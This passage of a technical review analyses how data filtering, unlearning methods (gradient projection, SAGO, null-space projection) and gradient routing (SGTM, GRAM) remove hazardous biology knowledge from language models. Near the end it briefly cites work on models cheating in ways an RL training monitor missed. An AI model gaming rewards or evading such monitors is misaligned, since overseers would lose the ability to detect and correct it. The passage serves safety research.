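| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

When each answer was scored separately, every filter brought the model's accuracy close to guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only a third to a half of the model's advantage over guessing. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, far more than the other safeguards in the study withstood. But they could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

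Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and using the classifier in the final phase reduced the drop to 0.1. The apparent gain in the last column comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47.1 in one of the paper's tables and 51.9 in another, so that gain may well be noise.

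The study gives less information about knowledge close to the target. Its separate test of harmless biology covers high-school and college questions but leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. This sensibly avoids counting hazardous knowledge as harmless, but it also excludes the subjects that filtering is most likely to damage. The main corpus had also already been deduplicated, so the experiment doesn't show how much near-duplicate clustering would add.

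### What 44% precision means for a retain set

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites 44% precision at 98% recall for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, but *Deep Ignorance* reports those figures for its keyword blocklist, not for its ModernBERT classifier.

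Suppose a retain set has 1,000,000 documents and 10,000 of them leak target content. At 98% recall, the filter flags 9,800 of the leaks and misses 200. If 44% of the flagged documents are leaks, the filter flags 9,800 / 0.44 ≈ 22,300 in total, so the retain set also loses about 12,500 harmless documents. That would be a small loss, about 1.3% of the harmless documents.

However, a filter's precision depends on how common leaks are. Let π be the share of documents that leak, r the recall, and f the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags. Then

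precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The 44% figure comes from a test set in which about 36% of the documents were hazardous, whereas only 1% of the documents in the example leak. The larger share of hazardous documents raises the filter's precision. For precision to be 44% on that test set, the blocklist must have flagged 69% of the harmless documents.

That 69% is too high because part of the test set consisted of web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so every harmless page among them counted as an error. O'Brien and colleagues also report results without these pages. Precision is then 58%, and the blocklist flags about 53% of the harmless documents, most of which are general biology papers and rewrites of them. On ordinary web text, it flags only 8.42% of all documents.

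The next table applies these rates to the million documents, with recall fixed at 98%.

| Assumption | Harmless documents lost | Leaks left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision stays at 44% | 12,500 | 200 | 44% |
| Filter flags 8.42% of all documents, as on web text | 74,400 | 200 | 12% |
| Filter flags 53% of harmless documents, as on biology papers | 527,000 | 200 | 2% |

The same blocklist could therefore remove a few percent of the text in a general retain set and more than half of the text in a biology retain set. Adding a classifier as a second stage would keep many of these documents, but would also miss some leaks that the blocklist had flagged.

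Checking a small random sample by hand is unreliable because leaks are rare. In the first row, about 978,000 documents remain after filtering, and 200 of them are leaks. A random sample of 1,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including even one leak, so finding none would be weak evidence that the retain set is clean. A better test is to plant known leaks, such as reworded forget documents, in the retain set and count how many the filter finds.

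Even a few missed documents can matter. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When filtering let even a small share of the Spanish stories through, the model became much better at predicting Spanish text. Spanish may be unusually easy to learn from leftover stories, because every story teaches the same vocabulary and grammar. If two hundred documents each leaked a different fact, the model would probably learn each fact less well.

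### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to discard a whole biology paper to remove one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to train models that know biology but not medicine. A classifier labelled each token of a web corpus as medical or not, and the models weren't trained to predict the medical tokens. In one version, the model still reads those tokens as context. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, which hides the medical content completely but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

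A comparison of token filtering and document filtering used models of 521 million parameters, trained at several thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical papers, the one with token filtering was better at predicting biology papers. The advantage grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

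The same idea could be used to split retain documents for unlearning. A developer could leave a hazardous paragraph out of the retain loss and train on the rest of the paper. This suits the capability aim, because a classifier can often recognise hazardous content from the text alone. It suits the influence aim less well, because whether a fact is unique to the forget set depends on what the retain set contains. A classifier that sees only the newspaper's sentence cannot tell that the magnitude of 6.2 is unique to the forget set and the city is not. Splitting documents for this aim would require fact matching like LUCID's.

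Rathi and Radford trained their models from scratch, whereas an unlearning method starts with a model already trained on the content. If a passage is left out of the retain loss, that loss no longer preserves it, but the forget term still has to remove it. Wu and colleagues found that models lost the other facts in a biography about as fast as the targeted ones.

### Partial and complete cleaning

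If no filter finds everything, it matters whether cleaning most of the data brings most of the benefit. The closest experiment is in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It studies conflicts between training samples that are all used for forgetting. These are not necessarily conflicts between a forget set and a retain set, so the experiment is only an analogy for overlap between forget and retain data.

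The experiment uses counterfactual tuning, which trains a model on invented facts in place of the real ones. These invented facts can contradict each other, as when one sample gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. In the usual training data, nearly half of the sample pairs had gradients pointing in partly opposite directions, compared with less than 10% for true text about the same person.

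To remove the contradictions, Ye and colleagues wrote one consistent false profile for each person, had a language model generate 500 passages from it, and replaced any passage that departed from the profile. Almost no pairs of these passages had opposing gradients. They then trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures of the clean and the original passages. The table shows its accuracy on facts to forget and facts to retain. The last column shows what Ye and colleagues call the retain cost, which is the fall in retain accuracy divided by the fall in forget accuracy, so lower is better. Its values are calculated here, with both falls measured from the original model's scores of 0.923 on the forget questions and 0.921 on the retain questions.

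| Share of clean passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

Forgetting improved only when all the passages were clean. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting samples weakens unlearning, and the forget scores support this. But a small share of conflicting samples had less effect on the retain cost. With 90% of the passages clean, the retain cost had already made about 70% of its total improvement, because the model kept more of the retained facts. Going from 90% to 100% clean greatly increased forgetting but lowered retain accuracy from 0.634 to 0.566. The clean passages also came from a different generation process, so their style may have contributed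 to the change.

A leaked document in the retain set may not behave the same way. Under the combined objective, the net coefficient for a shared document changes in proportion to the number of copies, which gives no reason to expect a sudden improvement when the last copy is removed. Removing different shares of the leaks from a retain set and then running an unlearning method would test this directly, but no experiment here did so.

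### The cost of strict cleaning

Deleting exact copies from the retain set does little harm, because a second copy of an article adds no knowledge to preserve. Semantic filtering does more harm, because the passages closest to the target are the most likely to leak it but also the ones an unlearning method needs to learn what to preserve.

WikiText is roughly equivalent to a retain set from which cleaning has removed nearly all the closely related text. When Li and colleagues used it for unlearning on Zephyr-7B, virology accuracy collapsed and accuracy on ordinary computer-security questions fell from 63.0% to 50.0%. In the larger Yi-34B, virology accuracy fell by about as much, from 56.6% to 27.7%, but computer security fell much further, from 84.0% to 46.0%. Accuracy across all of MMLU fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, so the average mostly hides these losses. Li and colleagues recommend that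 later work use the subject-specific sets instead, but unlearning nearly failed with those sets.

Stricter filtering can also add little protection. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of Wikipedia before training, their weak filter removed only biology articles, while their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million, only 8% more. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million.

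When the aim is to remove influence, strict cleaning can also change what counts as success. Suppose a developer deletes every restatement of the Tokyo earthquake from the retain set and trains the reference model on what remains. The reference model then contains no information about the earthquake, so an unlearning method that erases all knowledge of the earthquake appears to match it perfectly. The developer can avoid this by training the reference on the original retain set with only the missed copies removed, even if the unlearning method uses a more strictly cleaned version.

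## Training methods that tolerate leftover overlap

Even careful cleaning leaves some overlap between the forget and retain sets, so some training methods are designed to tolerate it. Gradient-editing methods change each unlearning update so that it does less harm to performance on the retain set. Localization methods steer the target knowledge during pretraining into a small part of the network that the developer can later delete. Knowledge that appears in both sets tends to survive gradient editing but not localization.

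### Projecting out the conflict

Let u be the gradient of the forget loss and r the gradient of the retain loss. As with the restated facts earlier, the inner product u · r determines how a forget step affects the retain loss, and a negative value means harm. Gradient projection removes the part of u that causes this:

ũ = u − (u · r / ‖r‖²) · r if u · r < 0, and ũ = u otherwise

The corrected update is perpendicular to r, so a small step leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. For example, if a model with two parameters has r = (2, 1) and u = (−3, 4), their inner product is −2 and ‖r‖² is 5. The corrected update is then ũ = (−2.2, 4.4), which has an inner product of zero with r.

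The idea comes from training one model on several tasks, where PCGrad is a well-known version. Wang and colleagues applied it to language-model unlearning as gradient rectified unlearning (GRU). A single small batch gives a noisy estimate of r, so GRU uses a running average over recent retain batches. It also caps the length of each update.

Their main example is the 5% version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The score is the logarithm of the p-value from TOFU's statistical test, so 0 means the test finds no difference from the retrained model. Gradient ascent scored −16.93 alone and −3.52 with GRU. If these are natural logarithms, as other published TOFU scores suggest, the p-value rose from about 4 in 100 million to 0.03. That is a big improvement, though the difference would still be detectable at the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the gain may come from the cap, since shorter updates alone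 would restrain gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues chose the cap and the averaging rate by searching a grid of 84 combinations.

### Deciding parameter by parameter

Projection treats many parameters as one vector, so some individual parameters can still move against the retain gradient. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sign-align gradient optimization (SAGO), which handles each parameter separately. It uses the value from u where u and r have the same sign, and the value from r where their signs differ.

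In the two-parameter example, SAGO's update is (2, 4), which is 37 degrees from r. PCGrad, as Xiao and colleagues apply it, adds the retain gradient to the projected one. The resulting update is (−0.2, 5.4), which is 66 degrees from r and still moves the first parameter slightly the wrong way.

The table shows their results with SimNPO as the forget loss. The WMDP and MMLU columns give accuracy in percent, where random guessing scores 25. The RWKU columns give ROUGE-L scores for knowledge about the famous people to be forgotten and for neighbouring knowledge that should be kept.

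| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | RWKU targets | RWKU neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| SimNPO + retain training | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| With projection | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| With SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

The paper describes the MMLU result as a recovery from 44.6% of the original accuracy to 94.0% with projection and 96.0% with SAGO. As shares of the original model's advantage over guessing, these figures are about 5%, 90% and 93%. Nearly all of the gain comes from projection, and SAGO adds about one percentage point of raw accuracy.

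The RWKU columns are more relevant to overlap, because MMLU mostly covers subjects far from hazardous biology. Even with SAGO, the model lost a third of its score on neighbouring knowledge, and it forgot slightly less of the target than with plain SimNPO. With NPO as the forget loss, SAGO improved both scores, raising the neighbour score from 13.1 to 41.7 and lowering the target score from 8.9 to 5.4.

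### Null-space projection

GRU protects the average loss on the retain set. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* instead protects the model's activations on each retain text. It inserts a small matrix after the feed-forward layer in each of several middle blocks and changes only these matrices.

The method first runs the retain set through the model and collects the activations as the columns of a matrix H_R. The eigenvectors of H_R H_Rᵀ with very small eigenvalues are directions in which the retain activations have almost no component. Let N be the projection onto all directions with eigenvalues below a threshold γ. The method replaces each change E to the inserted matrix with EN. E N H_R is then close to zero, so the retain activations pass through almost unchanged. Within this constraint, the method pushes each forget activation towards the opposite of an activation that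 would make the original answer more likely.

On Zephyr-7B, null-space projection reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.5% to 37.0% and MMLU from 60.8% to 48.7%. It did better on both than the RMU baseline, which reached 40.9% on biology and 42.4% on MMLU, though RMU removed more of the cybersecurity knowledge. But this RMU baseline was weak. Xiao and colleagues report 28.0% on biology and 50.1% on MMLU for RMU, on a model with almost the same starting scores. On the larger Yi-34B, null-space projection lowered MMLU by less than two points but left biology accuracy at 45.2%, down from 75.3%.

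In a test on TOFU, removing the projection substantially worsened utility and retained answers, so the projection seems to provide the protection. However, the WMDP experiments used WikiText as the retain set, so they hardly tested overlap.

### What projection does to a shared document

Suppose that document d is in both sets and that g is the gradient of its ordinary training loss. Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so u = −g, while r = g. The formula then gives

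ũ = −g + (g · g / ‖g‖²) · g = 0

The forget update disappears and the model keeps document d. SAGO even makes the model better at predicting d, because the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs for every parameter, so it uses the retain gradient throughout. PCGrad has the same effect when it adds the retain gradient back.

When a forget text and a retain text state the same fact, projection keeps a fraction 1 − s² of the update's effect on the forget loss, where s is the cosine similarity between the two texts' ordinary gradients. This fraction is 99% at a similarity of 0.1, 75% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.9.

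Keeping shared content is right for the independently reported Tokyo earthquake, but wrong for a missed reprint or a hazardous step that leaked into the retain set. The gradients are the same in all three cases, so no rule based on them alone can separate a useful shared fact from a leak. Wang and colleagues prove that GRU reaches a local optimum of the forget loss unless the forget and retain gradients become exactly opposed, and they suggest drawing a new batch in that case. This helps when the conflict arose by chance in sampling, but if the target itself has leaked, the conflict returns whenever both copies are sampled.

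Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, prove a related limit. They split the combined gradient into directions and show that, along any direction where the forget and retain gradients oppose each other strongly enough, a small step that improves one objective must worsen the other. Their method drops the directions where the combined gradient is weakest, because a small sum often means that larger forget and retain gradients have cancelled. This too leaves the contested content mostly unchanged. The average gain on TOFU was 0.0125.

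### Averages weaken the protection

The cancellation is complete only if r comes from d alone. In practice, r is an average over many retain documents. In the earlier example with 100 forget documents, 1,000 retain documents and one document in both, the shared document has a coefficient of −0.01 in the forget gradient. If all gradients are equally long and those of different documents are perpendicular, projection changes this coefficient to −0.00999, so the model forgets the document almost as fast as without projection. The plain combined objective, with a coefficient of −0.009, protects it slightly more.

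This happens because the projection only has to keep the average retain loss constant, which it can do even while the loss on one document rises. More overlap brings more protection. If all 100 forget documents were also in the retain set, the projection would remove 10% of each one's forget update. GRU is therefore unlikely to preserve a single fact that both sets state, whether that fact is useful or leaked.

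With null-space projection, a larger retain set doesn't weaken this protection. If a text is in both sets, its activations are among the columns of H_R, so the part of each activation that the method can edit is shorter than √γ, or 0.1 at the paper's usual setting of γ = 0.01. In the extreme case, which the paper states, N times the forget activations is zero and no permitted update can change them. A single leaked page protects its own text at the edited layers, so a developer who uses this method has to clean the retain set with particular care.

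A method that uses no retain set avoids such leaks. Wang and colleagues propose one that computes, for each forget text, the parameter change that fine-tuning on it would produce. It then subtracts that change from the model, leaving out the part whose subtraction would harm the other forget texts. On the same TOFU task, this scored −7.34 for forgetting and 0.53 for general utility, compared with −10.91 and 0.49 for NPO. The original model's utility was 0.63. But because the other forget texts now serve as the retain set, duplicates within the forget set matter more for this method than for the others. A second copy of an article would work against the removal of the first.

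### Reserving parameters for the target

Gradient routing (2024) lets a developer choose which parameters each piece of training data may update. The developer reserves some parameters for the target subject, trains the model so that knowledge of the subject collects there, and then deletes those parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov and colleagues, introduced a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM).

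In each layer, SGTM reserves a few attention heads and hidden units. It then divides the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Reserved parameters while the model reads | Parameters that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | On | Reserved only |
| Labelled retain | Off | All others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Training on labelled forget text stores knowledge of the target in the reserved parameters, while labelled retain text trains the rest of the network to work without them. Unlabelled text, which normally makes up most of the corpus, trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

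The 2024 version blocks gradients at the activations, which also alters the updates to other parameters and lets forget text affect some of the weights that remain after deletion. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. In a comparison on Wikipedia, the 2024 version finished training with losses that a simple filtered model had reached 20% of the way through its own training.

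### Absorption

The hypothesis behind gradient routing is that an unlabelled forget document leaks less than a document that a filter misses, even though it can still update every parameter. The proposed mechanism is called *absorption*. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in the target, an unlabelled text on that subject relies on them too, so its gradient mostly changes them.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on the bilingual children's stories described earlier, with Spanish as the target. They took a model trained with perfect labels, ran test stories through it without masking, and measured the length of the gradient relative to the length of the parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than English stories did, and larger ones there than in the other parameters.

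The evidence for the other parameters is weaker. English stories changed them only slightly more than Spanish stories did. If only gradient length mattered, those parameters would still learn a good deal from unlabelled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that gradient direction also matters, but they did not measure it. The model in this test had also never trained on mislabelled stories, so the test shows which parameters Spanish gradients affect after specialisation but not how specialisation develops when labels are missing.

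Absorption can also remove shared knowledge that should stay. If an encyclopedia entry about the Tokyo earthquake is unlabelled and resembles the forget text, the model may store the earthquake in the reserved parameters and lose it when the developer deletes them. Labelling the entry as retain text prevents this, because the reserved parameters are off when the model trains on retain text. But a hazardous paper mislabelled as retain text updates only the parameters that stay and cannot be absorbed, so doubtful documents belong in the unlabelled group.

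### The leakage ratio

To measure how much unlabelled forget text still reaches the remaining parameters, Shilov and colleagues compare SGTM with ordinary training. They train ordinary models on all the retain text plus increasing amounts of forget text, which gives a curve of forget loss against the number of forget tokens. They then take the forget loss of the SGTM model after deletion and read off how many tokens would produce it in ordinary training. The leakage ratio is

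forget tokens with the same effect in ordinary training / unlabelled forget tokens that SGTM trained on

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of 965,000 to 144 million is about 0.007. Filtering has a ratio of 1 by definition, because every forget token that the filter misses trains an ordinary model.

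The ratio is an average over all Spanish text, so it doesn't mean that 0.7% of facts survive. A rare fact could leak completely without noticeably changing the ratio. The ratio may also overstate how much comes from the unlabelled text, because in this experiment the labelled Spanish stories also updated the word embeddings, which the developer doesn't delete.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters and found that it fell as the models grew. In the largest model, the ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the models span only an eightfold range in size. The number of reserved units was fixed, so their share of each layer's hidden units fell from 12.5% to 3.1% as the models grew, and the larger models were trained on more text. Any of these changes could have contributed to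 the drop in leakage.

SGTM's lower leakage came with worse performance on English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, its final English performance was about what a model trained on filtered text had reached after 80% of its training. In tests with many combinations of labelling errors, SGTM nearly always performed worse on English than filtering did, but it removed Spanish better unless the labels caught every Spanish story.

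### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They added no artificial errors, because articles that Wikipedia's classifier assigns to medicine or chemistry can already contain a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with the weak and strict filters described earlier. Only the strict filter also removes the neighbouring subjects.

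The table gives the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could do as well with only 5% of its training compute, so the penalty should be high for biology and low elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

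SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much and damaged those subjects far less. Which result is better depends on how much the last few percent of biology knowledge matter, and they may matter a lot for a dangerous capability.

The 5% penalty on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper) also understates how much worse SGTM performs than the filtered models. Both filters have negative penalties because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the filtered models saw more general text. Compared with the weakly filtered model, SGTM's general performance corresponds to about 14% less compute.

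The removal held up well against further training on biology. The SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, as many as the strictly filtered model did. At first, though, the SGTM model relearned biology faster than a weakly filtered model with similar general knowledge, so part of the removal seems to have been shallow.

These results all measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so the experiment can't show whether they lost the ability to answer hazardous questions. Biology also made up 3.7% of the training tokens, probably a far larger share than any dangerous subject would have in a real corpus. Wybitul and colleagues have since trained further models with SGTM to study entanglement, but those models were the same size.

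### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest follow-up, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM gives every feed-forward layer a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. The developer can then delete a module for ordinary users and keep it for a vetted laboratory.

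The main experiment trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. GRAM also matched filtering in a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For both methods, the gap between the original and restricted models on virology, measured in compute, widened with model size. Even so, larger models were still better at virology after removal than smaller ones.

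In a smaller experiment on children's stories, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did after 65% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 61%. Stories on other topics teach most of the same language, which neither filtering nor GRAM removes.

In the test most relevant to leftover overlap, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM kept all its modules active on it. They found that GRAM then removed the sensitive subjects much better than filtering did. This is evidence of absorption in larger models than those of Shilov and colleagues. But the runs with up to 5 billion parameters had complete labels, so they don't show how absorption changes with model size.

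The missing labels were also random, and Roland and colleagues list other kinds of error as an open question. Overlap that survives cleaning isn't random. It would consist largely of restatements that don't resemble the labelled examples, and absorption may handle these less well. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence, though it concerns behaviour and not knowledge. The monitor used in training never flagged certain kinds of cheating, but the trained models mostly avoided those kinds too.

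Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop GRAM, calls the results preliminary and is unsure whether it will ever use the method in its production models.

### The need to train from scratch

SGTM and GRAM require the developer to choose what to remove before pretraining. That is feasible for virology, which a developer can expect to restrict, but not when a newspaper asks, a year after the model's release, to have one article removed.

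*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to knowledge that a model already has. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. The method freezes the shared parameters and trains only the experts and routers. Hazardous text updates a set of removable experts, while general text updates the original experts with the removable ones switched off. The paper's reasoning is that hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays because nothing in the general text reinforces it.

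That reasoning depends on the general text being clean. The method has only two groups of data and no unlabelled group, so a hazardous paper that leaks into the general text updates the original experts directly. It would preserve the knowledge that is supposed to decay, much as a leaked document does in an ordinary retain set.
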